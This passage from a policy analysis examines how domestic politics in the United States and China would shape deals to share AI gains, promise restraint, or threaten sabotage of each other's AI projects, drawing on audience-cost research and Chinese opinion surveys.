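A rapidly growing American lead would make continued payment harder to sustain. If *δ* is 0.85 but there is a one in ten chance before each stage that the United States will no longer need Chinese restraint, the effective *δ* falls to about 0.77, and paying is no longer worthwhile. Paying in stages limits how much China can lose at once, but it does not guarantee the later payments. Quek similarly argues that, in general, a state that could stop paying instalments may also need to tie its hands.

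Carrying out the deal in stages has a clear advantage at home, because Congress could see each act of restraint by the rival before paying for it. But opponents would get a new chance to stop the deal at every stage.

Firms and workers who profit from a deal can punish a leader for breaking it, which partly makes up for other voters' failure to do so. Most families would soon forget that a president had saved them the illustrative $380 a year, but a farmer who lost a fifth of the farm's sales would remember at the next election.

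American exporters would have a reason to defend the deal only if they lost something when their own government broke it. If China bought soybeans whether or not it received its share of AI profits, farmers would have no reason to defend the payments. China could make its purchases conditional on them. If the money came from AI companies' revenue, the payments could grow with that revenue, giving the companies more reason to lobby against them. Even if the two lobbies were evenly matched at first, the AI companies could have much more at stake than the exporters by year 6, unless the exporters' sales grew too.

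### What the next president might do

Even a penalty large enough for one president may not hold the next. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*: a government that means well today may become aggressive, because different people take office or because the same people change their minds as dominance comes within reach. In their model, China refrains from attacking only if:

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

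Here *p* is the chance that a peaceful American government turns into one that would trample China, *c* is China's loss from a war now, and *V* is its loss from being trampled. If China would lose 20 from a war and 100 from being trampled, it can tolerate a chance of up to 20%. Suppose each presidential election has a 10% chance of producing an aggressive government. The chance that at least one election has done so is 19% after two elections and 27% after three. The promise would therefore be enough for about two elections, no matter how sincere the president who made it was.

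China might accept that if it expected to catch up within eight years. Patell and Guest also point out that Chinese leaders may not be sure a decisive advantage is possible. If they put the odds at 50%, being trampled becomes half as likely, and they can tolerate a *p* of up to 40%. The promise would then hold through four elections. So a fairly weak promise might be enough to prevent an attack, unless China is already convinced that it faces disaster.

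### Promising restraint without sharing anything

Some writers would use promises instead of transfers or threats. Patell and Guest want the United States to consider promising not to trample its rivals. Mazarr proposes a mutual promise not to attack AI projects. A government could make both promises without giving China any money, chips or models.

Patell and Guest expect critics to call even this an undue concession. They reply that it is meant to benefit the United States by making a very destructive war less likely. Americans would only have to accept that the ability to destroy another country is not worth the risk of such a war. They add that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

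This is a stronger reply than advocates of sharing can give, because it involves no payment that an opponent could put in a campaign advertisement. Most voters probably don't expect their government to destroy China anyway. Restraint is also easier to continue, because it only requires not attacking, while sharing needs new money every year. But the charge of appeasement could return if China used its fear of American AI to demand further promises. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a country able to bind itself may face pressure to accept unreasonable limits as well as reasonable ones.

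A leader would need more than a speech to make the promise believable. Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, that Congress require consultation before the president uses force against another state. The wording would matter, because a 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack with AI-designed weapons might do neither. Congress could also demand faster reports on covert action and forbid the Pentagon to hide AI-derived weapons programmes from most of the members who oversee it. These changes would give more politicians the chance to object before an attack, and a president who ignored their objections would face opposition at home whether or not voters cared about China.

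Presidents have resisted such limits before, and Congress did not pass the bills that Patell and Guest cite. New rules about AI weapons might also alarm Beijing by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready. The government could ask AI companies to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the public documents that describe how their models should behave, but China would have trouble checking whether secret models had the same rule.

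Mazarr admits that there is too little trust between the two countries for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", includes protecting data centres, gathering better intelligence on Chinese AI, and investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. He wants each country to be able to retaliate after any attack, as the United States and the Soviet Union could in the Cold War. Each would then rely less on the other's word, so voters' willingness to punish a broken promise would matter less.

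Restraint on these terms would be easier to defend at home than sharing, but would achieve less. It would give China a reason not to attack, but China would still have reason to build its own AI as fast as it can. If the main danger is that one of the two countries loses control of a system it built in a hurry, Washington would still have to offer Beijing something in return for slowing down.

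## Domestic politics inside the rival state

If Washington offered Beijing a share of AI gains in return for slowing down, Chinese leaders would have to defend the bargain at home too. They might also have to yield to an American sabotage threat, make one of their own, or, if China took the lead in AI, share its gains with the United States. Voters cannot remove them, but other people in China might.

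### Who could punish a Chinese leader

Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that many dictators face audience costs because senior officials can remove them. These costs make a dictator's threats believable only if the officials can act together, they disapprove of backing down, and foreign governments know that the leader is at risk.

Officials find it hard to act together against a leader because they may go to prison if the plot fails. If each official would gain 10 from a successful removal and lose 90 from a failed one, joining makes sense only when the plot is at least 90% likely to succeed. If the leader has little power to punish plotters, so that they would lose only 10, a 50% chance is enough. Much therefore depends on who controls the secret police and senior appointments. Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB, so the Soviet officials who removed him in 1964 could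 secure its help first, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo.

Weeks tested the argument on military threats and clashes between 1946 and 1999. Other things being equal, a country had about a 27% chance of responding with military action when the challenger was a democracy or a single-party state, and a 48% chance when the challenger was a *personalist* ruler, who personally controls security and appointments. These figures don't measure whether anyone punished a leader. They also come from one of the datasets in which Downes and Sechser found many cases without a relevant threat.

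China may no longer fit the single-party category in which scholars have usually placed it. It abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Xi has a near monopoly on power within the party, which lets him reverse a policy as quickly as he adopts it. If so, Xi can back down more safely than his predecessors could, and foreign governments have less reason to think his threats bind him. The American public may not see it that way, since respondents surveyed by Takei and colleagues expected a dictator to suffer as much as an elected leader for making an empty threat.

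### How Chinese respondents judge a retreat

Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults online in 2014 and 2015. They repeated Tomz's American experiment with the first 3,261, making China the country that threatened an invader and then backed down. The table gives the rise in disapproval, in percentage points, compared with staying out.

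| What the government did before backing down | China | United States (Tomz) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed its forces | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and lost soldiers | 13 | 32 |

Chinese respondents punished their government for an empty verbal threat almost as much as Americans had, but were much more lenient if it had used its forces before backing down. Li and Chen suspect respondents gave it credit for showing some strength. A Chinese leader who regretted threatening an American AI lab might therefore order a small attack and stop there.

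Backing down raised disapproval by 6.3 points among party members and 11 points among everyone else. This counts against the idea that insiders are the ones who punish leaders for backing down, although hardly any of the Communist Party's roughly 100 million members could help to remove a leader.

The remaining 2,114 respondents read about a UN peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 8.7 points higher when China promised troops but never sent them or withdrew them early than when it stayed out. About six in ten of the respondents who disapproved and explained why mentioned China's reputation. This is mildly encouraging for a sharing deal, because it suggests that Chinese people would mind if their government promised to halt a training run and secretly continued it. But they would have to find out, and they may care less about a promise to a rival than about one to the United Nations.

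Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one hypothetical and one that reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats that were never carried out. Chinese leaders can probably sound tough about American AI fairly safely if they do not say exactly what they will do, so Washington should not read much into such statements.

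*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) describes the experiment most relevant to sabotage. In 2015, Quek and Johnston asked Chinese respondents about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader made concessions, and varied how the leader did so. Approval was higher than for a plain concession if the leader turned to economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, pointed to the cost of conflict for its development, or accepted UN mediation. It was lower if the leader backed down under American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. So the Chinese public might accept a halt to an AI project for safety or growth, but resent the same halt if an American president had publicly demanded it.

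Public anger has not pushed China into a war in recent decades. According to *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023), none of its foreign policy crises since a 1988 clash with Vietnam has become a war, partly because China has tended to de-escalate when it met strong resistance. But a crisis over a decisive advantage in AI could have much higher stakes than a dispute over reefs.

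All these survey results need some caution. Li and Chen's respondents were younger, better educated and more urban than the population, and people in China may hide their opinions from a stranger or a web form, a problem that China Leadership Monitor discusses. Comparing randomly chosen groups removes some of this problem, because each group has similar reasons to be careful. But if people are most careful when the government has just failed, the experiments understate how much they mind the failure. The experiments dated 2014 and 2015 also came before the contest over AI chips.

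### Turning public anger up or down

Chinese leaders can influence what the public hears and how it responds more than an American president can, and their decision to allow or prevent a protest can send a message abroad. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that allowing an anti-foreign protest is informative because protests are dangerous for the government and hard to repress. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Beijing let crowds besiege the American embassy. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, it kept students off the streets and released the American crew after 11 days.

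Foreign experts seem to take Chinese anger seriously. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, presented a hypothetical crisis to 799 experts in nine countries. While the crisis was kept private, the Americans were the most confident that China would back down. When they learned about Chinese public opinion, American, British and Australian experts were especially likely to raise their estimate of China's resolve. But the publicity also made experts more inclined to approve a military response than to compromise. The Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports a similar result from a 2022 experiment in 11 countries, in which publicised Chinese anger was more likely to provoke than to deter. Beijing could use protests to make an AI threat more convincing, but might provoke a harsher American response.

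Lowering the pressure is easier in some ways, because censors can delete critical posts online. Of Li and Chen's respondents who disapproved of the government's conduct, 52% said they would forward such posts and 23% said they would write their own. Li and Chen cite 2013 research that found censors tolerated a good deal of criticism, even of leaders, but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets.

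The government can also try persuasion. *Managing Nationalism* (Quek and Chan, 2024) tested the Chinese government's methods of calming anti-foreign feeling. The methods made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when they did not change how people felt about the rival. They worked less well on very patriotic citizens, who are presumably the most likely to protest.

This control has limits. In late 2022 protests over Covid restrictions spread across several Chinese cities, and the government dropped the policy within weeks. A crowd that gathers to denounce America may also start to complain about its own leaders, so Beijing has a reason not to encourage it.

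### Could Beijing hide a surrender?

In the earlier example, stopping an AI project would do the Chinese leader 20 units of harm in private or 50 in public, and sabotage would do 60. A public threat therefore worked only if Washington was at least 83% likely to carry it out. Suppose censors could prevent two-thirds of the harm that publicity adds. The threshold would then fall to (20 + 10)/60, or 50%. Censorship would make it easier for China to comply with an American threat, while a US president who gave way to a Chinese threat would have no comparable protection.

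Censors could not hide the halt from the generals, security chiefs and laboratory directors who worked on the project. If Weeks is right about single-party states, a Chinese leader has most reason to fear these people. If Xi has a near monopoly on power, they may object but do nothing. Foreign analysts cannot be sure which is true, and a president who guessed wrong might make a demand that no Chinese leader could safely meet.

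Washington would also have to keep quiet if Beijing backed down, because Chinese readers would eventually hear of any announcement. Silence would be politically difficult for a president facing criticism for weakness on China, who would be tempted to publicize the policy's greatest success.

Chinese officials could call a corrupted training run a technical fault, but physical damage would be harder to hide, because people would film a burning data centre before censors could stop them. An American missile strike would give Chinese citizens images of the damage and a foreign government to blame. Their leaders might then find it very hard not to respond.

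### Would a share look like second-class status?

Pollsters do not seem to have asked Chinese people whether they would accept American AI gains in return for restraint. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about trade and technology. *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 adults that a Chinese firm conducted from October 2025 to January 2026. Most (57%) expected a balanced trade deal with the United States, 29% expected large American concessions, and only 5% expected large Chinese ones. In a trade war, 62% would want their government to retaliate even if this harmed China's economy.

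Their answers about chips were tougher still. Asked how China should respond to continued American restrictions, 40% chose limiting rare earth exports, 35% investing more in China's chip industry, 21% evading the restrictions through other countries, and 4% negotiating with Washington. Few people seem to want China to ask for access to American technology, so an offer that required Beijing to ask would be unpopular from the start.

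Nevertheless, many in China would welcome cooperation between equals. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports from the same survey that 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's security, yet 68% thought the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation and 53% thought so for public health. American voters prefer sharing medical research to sharing AI, while the Chinese public may be more interested in the technology. According to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026), one of the survey's authors said the Chinese public sees a "G2 world" and expects the United States to meet it on those terms.

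An offer of older, monitored models that Washington could switch off would conflict with that expectation. This version would be the easiest to defend in Congress, but in Beijing it would look like dependence. Partly for this reason, Chinese officials have already discouraged companies from even buying American chips. A jointly owned laboratory, or an exchange in which China also supplied something valuable, would suit Chinese opinion better but would frighten far more members of Congress.

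Both leaders would want to claim victory, which could also cause trouble. During the trade war, Quek and Koo (2024) tested what they call *Win-Win Deescalation*. Beijing could reduce public disapproval of backing down by describing the result as a win, but this worked less well when Washington also claimed a win, even if America had backed down. An American president who sold a sharing deal to voters as a triumph over China could make it unpopular in China.

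Chinese public opinion responds to events. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 1,002 people that was under way when the two governments announced a trade truce in May 2025. Support for friendly cooperation was 18% before the announcement and 28% after it. Among people who thought China had the stronger economy, 25% wanted to limit American power, compared with 15% of all respondents. If Chinese confidence keeps growing, a deal that leaves China in second place may become harder to accept.

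Chinese experts show more interest in limited safety cooperation than in pooling technology. According to an article in China-US Focus, the risks of institutional cooperation on sensitive technology often seem to outweigh the benefits from the Chinese perspective while distrust is so deep. The article recommends working on shared AI risks instead. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also wants to separate managing risks from competing over capabilities. Neither speaks for the government, but their position leaves little room for trading a halt in development for a share of profits.

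### If China had more to share

In public, the Chinese government prefers to present itself as willing to share AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, particularly with developing countries. Such speeches would make it awkward for Beijing to reject sharing in principle. But China gains friends and customers by helping poorer countries, so its offers to them are little evidence of whether it would help the United States.

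Chinese people seem fairly tolerant of aid to friendly governments. In the Carter Center's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), 56% supported economic help for North Korea despite the sanctions against it. More people supported than opposed negotiating over hypothetical Philippine proposals in which China would retreat on claims in the South China Sea and Manila would reduce its military cooperation with the United States. So there may be support for concessions made in exchange for security. Support for paying the United States, which 73% regard as a threat, would be much harder to win, and no survey has tested it.

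### What each side could credibly offer or threaten

The United States would probably find it harder than China to share AI gains. Beijing doesn't need yearly approval from an opposition-controlled legislature, can keep the payments out of the news, and can silence a company that objects. It could start a transfer quickly and continue it through a scandal that would end an American programme.

That freedom also makes a Chinese promise less reliable, because if Xi can reverse a policy overnight, he can break a promise as quickly. Even with only a 5% chance of reversal each year, a ten-year promise would have about a 60% chance of lasting the full term. Xi is 73, so a deal might also have to outlast him, and nobody outside the party's leadership knows how a successor would treat it. Washington would therefore have as much reason as Beijing to want deposits and staged payments.

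Receiving is the harder role for China. Its leaders could justify an equal exchange but would struggle to justify an allowance, which the US Congress would more readily approve. Terms that make a deal easier to approve in one country make it harder to approve in the other, so the two countries' win-sets, Putnam's term for the deals each could get approved at home, may overlap only on small matters such as accident reporting or medical research.

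China could yield to a sabotage threat more easily in private than in public, which strengthens the case for keeping American threats private. A private Chinese threat would work only if an American president could slow the country's AI companies without explaining why, but Congress, the press and the companies would all want an explanation.
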